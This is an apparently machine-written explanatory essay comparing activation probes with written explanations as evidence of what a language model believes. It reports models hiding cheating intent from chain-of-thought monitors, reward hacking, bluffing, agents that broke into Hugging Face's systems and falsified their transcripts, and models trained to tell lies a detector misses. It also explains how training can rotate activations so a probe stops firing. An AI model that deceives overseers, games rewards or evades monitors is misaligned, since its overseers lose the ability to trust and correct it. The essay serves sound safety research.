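# Whether neural activations escape the model's choice in a way that written explanations do not

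## Two places to look for what a model believes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. During training, the network picks up a lot of information about the world, and its users often need to know what it takes to be true, such as whether it represents the program it has just written as safe to run. They can look at the model's written explanations or at its activations. A written explanation is any text in which the model states its reasons, its theory or its reasoning. This includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models generate before a final answer. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes while it processes text.

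Some researchers think activations are safer evidence of what a model believes than its written explanations, because they weren't selected to persuade a reader. Others reply that training shapes activations too, and that whoever reads them decides what to look for.

"Belief" is a loose word for what both sides are trying to find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and uses the common-sense meaning. It addresses the wider problem behind the dispute, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its questioners cannot check.

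People choose between text and activations when they design AI systems as well as when they audit them. Some designs have the AI write out its theories for people to inspect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Other designs leave the knowledge inside an opaque network, where researchers try to read it from the activations.

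### From text to activations and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, and that list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer does two things. An attention step gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then works on each position by itself. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds something to it:

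new activation = old activation + attention update + feed-forward update

This is the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), put into words. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel: every component reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. An activation, then, is the list of numbers at a given layer for a given piece of input. (Much of the literature says "representation" instead. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the two words interchangeably.)

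The model produces text only after the last layer. The network rescales that layer's activation and multiplies it by a table of learned weights, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one.

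Each pass through the network computes thousands of numbers at every layer but outputs only one token, and the rest can't be seen unless someone records it. But text and activations are not independent evidence, because each affects the other. The activations produce the written explanation, and once the model has written, for example, "this code is safe," those words become part of the input from which it computes later activations.

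### Reading a property with a probe

Nobody can tell by looking at a list of several thousand numbers whether it has anything to do with safety. The usual tool for the job is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

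Here w·h is short for w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over the whole list, and b shifts every score by the same amount. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe flags the case. For a toy activation of three numbers, h = (1, 0.5, −2), with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, so a probe with a threshold of zero would flag it. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along that direction.

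The weights come from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind team runs prompts labelled as attack or no attack through the model and records the activations at one fixed layer near the middle of the network. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels as well as they can. Each token in a prompt has its own activation, so the simplest version averages the score over all the tokens. Running the finished probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google now uses probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

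Other papers use variations of this method. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) takes the activation only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs a rating. It rescales each number in the activation by that number's average and spread over the training examples, and sets the threshold at zero. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) computes its direction without an optimiser, by subtracting the average activation of a model's failed attempts at a problem from the average activation of its successful ones.

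A probe can fit its training examples without having found any real signal. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), each activation supplies 8,192 numbers, and there are only 100 labelled prompts. With that many weights to adjust, a probe will separate the two groups perfectly whether or not the activations carry any signal, so it should be scored only on prompts it was not trained on. The study then shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure 200 times per layer to find how high a probe can score when the labels are meaningless, which is the level a real result has to beat.

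Reports on probes often give two figures. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that a detector flags. Raising the detector's threshold lowers this rate but makes the detector miss more positive cases. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any particular threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two attacks score 3 and 1 and two harmless prompts score 2 and 0, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains the same measure in medical statistics as the chance that a random patient gets a higher test value than a random healthy person.

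A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false-positive rate. If every attack scores higher than 90% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 10%, the AUROC is 0.9, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at 1% misses every attack. Someone who plans to act on a probe's output therefore needs to know what share of attacks it catches at a stated false-positive rate.

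### Three senses of "choice"

When people argue over whether activations escape a model's choice, they tend to run together three quite different things that "choice" can mean.

Training selects one of many possible networks by moving the weights towards whatever scores better on the training objective. The model makes no decision in this process, but the process can still favour outputs that please a grader. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can reward correct answers about the readings, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot directly reward correct answers about it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of network that such training might produce, using terms that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2021. A "direct translator" reports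 what the network internally represents. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence the judge can see. If the two give the same answers throughout training, the reward does not favour either.

Friedl and colleagues formalise this by proving that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not show that such training usually goes wrong, and the paper identifies circumstances in which correct feedback does reward honest answers.

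A running model may also control what it produces. Its weights are fixed, but its text and activations both depend on the input, which can contain instructions or a reason to hide something. A chatbot can adjust its text on request, for example by rewriting a paragraph in a friendlier tone. It is less obvious that a model can adjust its own activations, but *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the models tested can do so to some degree when told to.

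The reader is the person or program that draws a conclusion from the text or the activations. A reader with a probe decides which property to look for, which examples count as instances of it, which layer and token to examine, and where to put the threshold. As a small example, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the best AUROC across all the layers examined and picks the best layer by those same scores, as the paper itself points out. Even if every layer held only noise, the highest of many scores would tend to be above 0.5, the chance level.

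Most of the dispute is about training. The case for activations is that graders read and reward text, while ordinarily nobody rewards an activation for being convincing. The reply is that activations are learned outputs too, since the optimiser improves the text by changing the weights that compute the activations. The defence of written theories rests on the hope of training a system to write what is probable instead of what pleases. Evidence on how far written explanations suit their readers is also mostly about training, and partly about what the model does while running. Experiments on activation control are only about the running model. The complaint that probes find whatever their makers look for is about the reader. Tools that translate activations into text involve both training and the reader, because a model has to learn to write the translation and the reader has to decide whether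 to believe it.

### How selection to persuade destroys evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates the problem with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, who will claim that the winning bidder's box holds the diamond. The arguer writes this conclusion at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above it with every sign in its favour and omits the rest. All of the signs may be real, but the bids settled the conclusion before the arguer looked at any of them. A listener can therefore infer from the conclusion who paid more, but almost nothing about where the diamond is. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and only then works out a probability. That probability is evidence because it would have been different had the signs been different.

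*Filtered evidence*, a short definition of the term, allows that evidence selected to support a hypothesis can still be useful if treated with care. Its usefulness depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

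The figures from here on are illustrative. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 programs, of which 100 (1%) are unsafe. At first, it writes "safe" for about 95% of the safe programs and 10% of the unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, and only about 0.1% of the programs it calls safe are unsafe, so its answer is useful evidence. Now suppose that further training rewards the model whenever a reader believes the program is safe. It still writes "safe" for about 95% of the safe programs, but now also for about 90% of the unsafe ones. The ratio drops to 95/90, or about 1.06, and about 0.95% of the programs it calls safe are unsafe, compared with 1% of all the programs. The explanations may read as well as before, or better, but they now provide almost no evidence about whether a program is safe.

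A probe that catches 95% of unsafe programs at a false-positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 95/1, or 95. Among 10,000 programs, 100 of them unsafe, it flags 95 unsafe programs and 99 safe ones, so a flag raises the probability that a program is unsafe from 1% to 95/194, about 49%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reports a rough medical guideline that treats a ratio between 1 and 2 as minimal evidence and one above 10 as large and often conclusive. The probe's ratio is well above 10, but a flagged program is still about as likely to be safe as unsafe, because unsafe programs are rare. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a program more closely before deciding whether to reject it.

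The ratio of 95 also depends on error rates measured on whatever examples the reader happened to test, and those rates can change. Kramár and colleagues report that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones, and input length routinely varies when people use a model. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 1% to 10%, the ratio would fall to 9.5 and a flagged program would have about a 9% chance of being unsafe. The catch rate could also fall, either because training penalised flagged activations or because the model could alter its own. If it fell to 2% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the ratio would be 2. A flag would then raise the probability from 1% to about 2%, making the probe nearly as uninformative as the model's own assurance.

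## The case that activations are not selected to persuade

A probe is useful only as long as the activations it reads keep their link to the property its makers want to detect. Training can break the corresponding link for text, as in the example where a model earned a reward whenever a reader believed a program was safe. People who prefer activations think that ordinary training does nothing comparable to them. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

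1. Training rewards a model's text partly for its effect on the people or programs that read and score it.
2. Training keeps a pattern of activations because later layers use it to compute the text.
3. Ordinary training never shows activations to a reader, so no reader's verdict on them changes the weights.
4. Selection can favour what pleases a reader only if the reader's reaction feeds back into the selection.
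5. So ordinary training does not shape activations to suit what a reader wants to hear.

There is good evidence that scoring text changes what it reveals. When developers penalised reasoning models for writing down plans to cheat, the models mostly went on cheating and hid their intent, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). But developers don't score all text this way. A model first learns language by predicting existing documents, and nobody scores those predictions for persuasiveness. Developers can also reward final answers without scoring the chain of thought, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends.

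The premise about later layers matters because a model often needs accurate information to write a dishonest explanation. Suppose training has taught a model to draw graders' attention away from bugs in its programs. The network has to compute where the bugs are to do this, and the model would get worse at hiding them if training erased that information from its activations. Henry (2026) makes the general point in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that a model has to represent a concept before it can act on it or avoid it. The premise is weaker for a model that misleads without working out the truth. A model that has learned to write "safe" about every program doesn't need to compute whether any of them is safe, so a probe may not find that information.

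Henry's example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then weakened directions in its activations that they thought carried this suspicion. The model voiced the suspicion less often, and weakening some of the directions led it to misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Weakening random directions had neither effect. So the model was using the information, as the premise requires. But it had already disclosed the suspicion in its text, and the experiment added evidence that the suspicion affected its behaviour.

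Developers do not usually show activations to a reader during training, but they can change this practice. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the interpretability company Goodfire announced a method in November 2026 that rewards models according to what a probe detects. The optimiser also changes activations indirectly whenever it improves the text, and critics of the argument start from this point.

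Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion rules out only errors that come from selection to persuade. Evidence from activations could still be wrong for other reasons, just as a badly calibrated thermometer gives wrong readings without being biased towards the temperature its owner hopes for.

Some defenders extend the claim from training to the running model. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, suggests that models "may not exert control over what they represent as true or false." Henry writes that reading a model's computation "doesn't need the model's cooperation the way a transcript does." He has in mind a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators had to work mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR, one of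 the investigating organisations, found that the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts and had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Nobody seems to have read the agents' activations. Henry, who builds probes, adds that he has not yet shown that they work against agents that know about them.

### Detectors that rest on behaviour

Berger also gives a reason to distrust any lie detector that relies on behaviour alone. Suppose a developer tries to make a model honest by penalising every answer that evaluators recognise as deceptive. Successful deception goes unrecognised, so it escapes the penalty. The evaluators are using visible conduct as a proxy for deception, and the training rewards the model for passing their test, which could make it better at deceiving.

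The same thing can happen with automated monitors. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that detects reward hacking early in training may later fail to detect it, because penalties based on the monitor's output reinforce the hacks it misses.

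A truth probe, which predicts from activations whether the model represents a statement as false, seems to avoid the problem. A skilful liar still has to represent the lie as false, even if the lie convinces evaluators. But a model can deceive people without lying to them. Berger gives the example of *Bronston v. United States*. When asked at a hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Mr. Bronston answered that his company had once had one. This was true, but it gave the false impression that he had never had one himself.

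Berger tested whether truth probes catch misleading answers that are not false. He trained the probes on true and false statements in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then ran 97 questions through the models, each with three prepared answers: an honest one, a lie, and a misleading one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. The other two models showed a similar gap between lies and misleading answers. The probes improved when Berger trained them on statements placed in a short dialogue. In Llama, they then flagged 74% of the misleading answers and only 7% of the honest ones.

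Berger supplied the answers, so the experiment shows how the probes classify misleading sentences. A model that chose to mislead might produce different activations. The experiment still exposes a gap in the argument, because even a model that can't control what it represents as false can get past a truth probe by choosing a different sentence.

### Cues, signals and natural meaning

Biologists draw a similar distinction between signals and cues. John Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003, cited in Billings and Blumstein 2019) define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A cue also informs whoever notices it, but animals produce it inadvertently or as a by-product of something else (Oxford University Press, *Chapter 1 Summary*, a study aid). For example, a male frog's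 call is a signal to female frogs, while the carbon dioxide that people exhale as waste is a cue to mosquitoes.

On this analogy, text that training has rewarded for its effect on readers is a signal, and activations are cues. The analogy doesn't depend on genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that learning is also a selective process and that the definition of a signal could be revised to cover learned signals.

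Activations are cues only to an outsider with a probe. Inside the network they work much like signals, because later layers respond to them and training keeps them for that reason. The outsider is like a bat that hunts frogs by listening for their mating calls. A frog can't easily make its call useless to the bat without also making it less useful to females. Similarly, one objective trains all of a network's layers together, so training doesn't favor earlier layers that mislead later ones, and the outsider benefits from that.

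Text can be a signal and still be true. Receivers are unlikely to have evolved a response to signals that carried no useful information, and people learn a great deal from text that was written to persuade them. A cue can also become a signal. The Oxford summary describes how this can begin when an animal slightly exaggerates something that another animal already watches. If both benefit, evolution exaggerates it further. The equivalent for a model would be a developer using a probe's outputs in training.

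Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, drew a related distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains as one state of affairs indicating another through some kind of causal relation. Three rings on a bus's bell have non-natural meaning, because the conductor uses them to tell people that the bus is full. Grice compares showing Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him, since otherwise it might be a doodle.

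A reader takes a written explanation as a statement of the model's reasons, whereas an activation can be evidence even though nobody meant to tell the reader anything. This supports the claim that a reader can learn from activations without trusting what the model says.

The comparison can't establish that a probe is accurate. Grice notes that nobody can say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles. Natural meaning guarantees truth only because we don't apply the word "meant" when the sign is wrong, so a reader still has to find out whether a probe's score is correct. Grice also imagines leaving someone's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner. The handkerchief has no non-natural meaning, because the plan depends on the detective not noticing that anyone intended to persuade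 him. So someone may have arranged evidence for its effect even when it carries no speaker's message.

### Reading truth without trusting the output

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the preference for activations into an early experimental method. They worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat human errors, and that a model trained to win high ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. They proposed searching the activations for something that behaves as truth should, without using the model's answers or human labels.

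Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It pairs each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which word is present. A linear probe turns each adjusted activation into a probability that the statement is true. Let p₊ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "No" version. The optimiser adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

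loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, if p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two values of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final estimate for "Yes" is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85 in the first case.

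The loss cannot determine which end of the scale is "true", because swapping the ends leaves it unchanged. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe how one could, in principle, choose between the two without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) with six language models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards particular labels. An ordinary probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of what the activations contained.

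Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompts to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations seem to have held correct answers that it did not output. However, correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. With activations from the part of UnifiedQA that generates its output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

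*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of these results comes from using paired statements, and that the consistency requirement may matter little. Burns and colleagues' own figures support this, since simply clustering the differences between paired activations gave about 70% accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the most prominent feature left after the averages are removed need not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues say that they did not test the method on models that were actively lying, the case where distrust of the output matters most.

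### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes to detect deception from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used two separate training datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings where the model deceived people, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

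The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses, so a deceptive response was 95 to 99 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary chat.

The ratio only holds for telling deception apart from ordinary chats. Apollo Research's own summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), acknowledges that the probe may partly detect text related to deception instead of deception itself. The probe might also partly detect that the model is being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes on the same Llama model can separate test prompts from real deployment prompts. The high AUROCs are some reassurance, because they compare honest and deceptive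 responses within the test scenarios. But the 1% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary chats, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest trader who had been tempted to cheat.

A more serious difficulty for the argument is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, detected Llama's deceptive responses about as well as the best probes did, using only the transcripts. It did so even though the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes. If the deception is visible in the transcript, the probes' success at detecting it can't show that activations contain something the text conceals. The result doesn't refute the argument either, since a fair test needs deception that a careful reader of the text would miss. Apollo Research names such a test as the next thing to try.

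The probe flagged some honest confessions of earlier deception, which suggests that it responded to deception as a topic. It also flagged a plainly honest response for no reason the researchers could find. Unexplained mistakes like this do not affect the premises about training, but they weaken the inference from an activation to a belief, because they show that nobody fully knows what the probe detects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call probes promising for future monitoring but not yet sufficient as a robust defence.

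### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) makes a stronger claim for activations. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, studied three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. The reported behaviour includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem.

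To find a signal for this, the researchers wrote simple synthetic code examples and computed a direction by subtracting average activations, the same basic technique as in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither looks like the synthetic code, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a coding habit. But this check has the same weakness as Apollo Research's probe, because it shows that the direction responds to writing about cheating, which a model can process without cheating.

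Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when they monitor the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The GPT-4o comparison did not show this kind of advantage. The result counts in favour of activations if both monitors flag a similar share of innocent attempts, since any detector catches more hacks when its threshold is lower. Goodfire also argues that using a second language model to judge every output is slow and prohibitively expensive. A probe could be worth using for its speed and lower cost alone, even if it caught nothing that a text monitor would miss.

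A flag is also more likely to be correct when the behaviour is this common. When 1% of programs were unsafe, a program flagged by a probe with a likelihood ratio of 9.5 had only about a 9% chance of being unsafe. If half of all attempts are hacks, an attempt flagged with the same likelihood ratio has about a 90% chance of being a hack.

Other work on reward hacking gives mixed evidence about what activations add. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* finds that signals of hacking often appear early in a response, so a probe might flag it before the model finishes. However, in the experiment described in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the hacks were obvious enough to verify from the output. Subtle hacks, where a probe would help most, almost never appeared during training. A probe can also outperform a language model without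 detecting anything hidden. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor does poorly with unfamiliar kinds of data. Probes often do better, but so does a simple analysis of word frequencies in the text.

The argument makes its clearest prediction about models trained with rewards for evading a monitor of their written reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* studies such models, which learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continue to misbehave. It reproduces the effect in open models and concludes that probes can still detect the misbehaviour. The training signal depends on the monitor's judgement of the text and not on anything found in the activations, so this result is more relevant to the argument than a probe's high score on deception that GPT-4o could spot in a transcript.

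## The case that activations are learned outputs

The same weights produce a model's text and its activations, so critics of the case for activations argue that training can reshape both to fit whatever is rewarded. They think activations look trustworthy mainly because developers have seldom rewarded a model for having particular activations.

The defenders' argument allows for some of this, since it rules out only changes that come from a reader's verdict. So the two sides disagree about how strongly different kinds of training affect activations, and whether those effects would mislead someone using a probe.

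### How a reward reaches the activations

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, a person or program gives it a reward, and the optimiser changes the weights so that highly rewarded texts become more likely. Let y be the text, p(y) the probability that the model writes it, h the activations it computes along the way, and R(y, h) the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward:

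J = E[R(y, h)] = Σ p(y) R(y, h)

The sum runs over all possible texts. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J would rise with a small increase in each weight, and the optimiser moves the weights in that direction. Both p(y) and h depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two parts:

∇J = Σ R(y, h) ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇R(y, h)

Nobody can add up every possible text. But ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), which turns both sums into averages that the optimiser can estimate from a sample of the model's texts:

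∇J = E[R(y, h) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇R(y, h)]

The average on the left is a selection term. Each sampled text moves the weights in the direction that makes that text more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. This term uses the reward only as a number, and it changes h only because p(y) and h depend on the same weights. The average on the right is a direct term, which measures how the reward would change if the activations changed but the text stayed the same, so it changes h directly. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, computes only the selection term.

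In ordinary training, the reward depends only on the text, so the direct term is zero anyway. Activations change only as a side effect of changes to the text.

A developer could also run a probe on the activations and include its verdict in the reward as a plain number. Policy-gradient training would still ignore the direct term, so the verdict could only make some texts more likely relative to others. Suppose a model writes text A or text B with probability ½ each, and ∇log p for one weight is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so raising that weight makes A more likely. If each flag lowers the reward by 1 and the probe flags only A, the average push on the weight is ½ × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.25, and A becomes less likely. If the probe flags both texts, the average push is ½ × (−1) × 0.5 + ½ × (−1) × (−0.5) = 0. An equal penalty on every text has no effect on average because the pushes cancel.

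The pressure is much more direct if the developer differentiates through the probe. The optimiser then computes how each weight affects the probe's score and changes the weights to lower that score. This direct term moves the activations even if the probe flags every text, and the text doesn't have to change.

Researchers often run the probe on a frozen copy of the model from before training, rather than on the model being trained, and give that copy the finished text. A frozen network always computes the same activations from the same text, so the probe's output depends only on the text and the direct term is again zero.

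### A change that leaves the output alone

A toy example shows why critics worry about the direct term. In it, an activation consists of two numbers, h = (1, 0.5). Later layers double the 1 (the "used number") to produce an output of 2, and they ignore the 0.5 (the "spare number").

If training changes the spare number to −0.75, the output is still 2. A probe that reads only the spare number, with a threshold of zero, would have flagged the old activation but doesn't flag the new one. An optimiser that differentiates through this probe and lowers the spare number by 0.25 at each step reaches −0.75 in five steps. This carries no penalty on the task, because the output never changes. A probe that reads the used number is tied more closely to the computation. To lower that probe's score, the optimiser has to change the output, which any reward for the right output discourages.

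Most real probes combine many numbers, so they can depend on both kinds. A probe with weights of 1 and 2 would score the old activation at 1 + 1 = 2 and the new one at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it would stop flagging too. A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much it relies on spare numbers, since those numbers may have tracked the property accurately before anyone trained the model against the probe.

Even the used number can change during training, because the optimiser trains the later layers as well. If the number becomes −1 and the later layers learn to multiply it by −2, the output is still 2, but the score of a probe on that number has gone from 1 to −1. The network has kept the information and changed how it encodes it. So the premise that training keeps a pattern of activations because later layers use it holds only for the information the model needs. A fresh probe could still find that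 information, but an old probe may no longer work because it reads a particular direction.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 essay, expects developers to use interpretability in training, but argues that a simple penalty on a probe would fail. The optimiser takes a long time to change a large circuit, but can very easily rotate a single representation slightly. On this account, it will usually stop the probe from firing long before it removes the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

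### Drift under ordinary training

Training can disrupt a probe even when the reward does not depend on activations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model earned a fixed reward for claiming that the goal follows, even without a proof. If it claimed that the goal does not follow, it had to list everything that does, and it earned a reward only if a program accepted the list. When the goal did not follow, the model could therefore falsely claim that it did and be certain of a reward.

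In ten runs, the model ended up bluffing almost all the time. Before training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to separate the two kinds of puzzle, and they applied it unchanged to the bluffing models. It still ranked the puzzles well, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores of puzzles whose goal does not follow had shifted so much that the probe, at its original threshold, classified 55 to 98% of them as puzzles whose goal follows, which is also what the models claimed. In runs that ended honestly, the probe was right 91 to 99.6% of the time at the same threshold.

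This result supports both sides. Although the reward depended only on text, the probe's outputs shifted in the same direction as the bluffs, and anyone using the old threshold would have believed most of them. But the models' activations still distinguished the puzzles after their text no longer did, so someone with some freshly labelled puzzles could have reset the threshold and caught most of the bluffs.

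The probe's score can drift this way even when training doesn't target the probe. If a training step changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the score changes by roughly Δ · ∇(w·h), where the gradient is again taken over the model's weights. That product is zero only if the step is perpendicular to the gradient, which nothing in ordinary training ensures.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured a similar coupling between puzzles whose goal follows and puzzles whose goal does not. In their starting model, a training step moved the answers on both kinds by almost the same amount, so rewarding the model for correctly saying that a goal follows also made it say so more often when that was false. Even in runs where the rewards modestly favoured honesty, the share of honest answers fell from 99% to between 84 and 94% before it recovered. The extra bluffs came from weights that the two kinds of puzzle share,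 not from selection for bluffing, and text and activations share weights in the same way.

### Rewarding lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a probe's output does affect the reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened and that app usage is up 12%.

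In the study's scenario, a developer has two kinds of labellers. Cheap ones prefer a pleasing lie to the truth, and expensive ones can recognise lies. To save money, the developer trains a lie detector on a small share of the data and sends only flagged answers to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie the detector misses, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a lie it catches. The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they used for most experiments.

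They then trained models on the resulting labels by two methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them, and the optimiser reinforces those that score above the group's average. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from its own answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without generating new ones.

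The training method made a large difference. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied on most questions, and on over 85% in some runs. DPO kept the rate under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model lied about 22% of the time, so DPO left it roughly as honest as before or somewhat more honest.

The rewards make the GRPO result more troubling than the percentages alone would. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. At a detection rate of 60%, the model would earn 0.2. Models that still learned to lie at such detection rates must have learned which lies the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave report that the models' lies evaded the training detector with very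 high probability.

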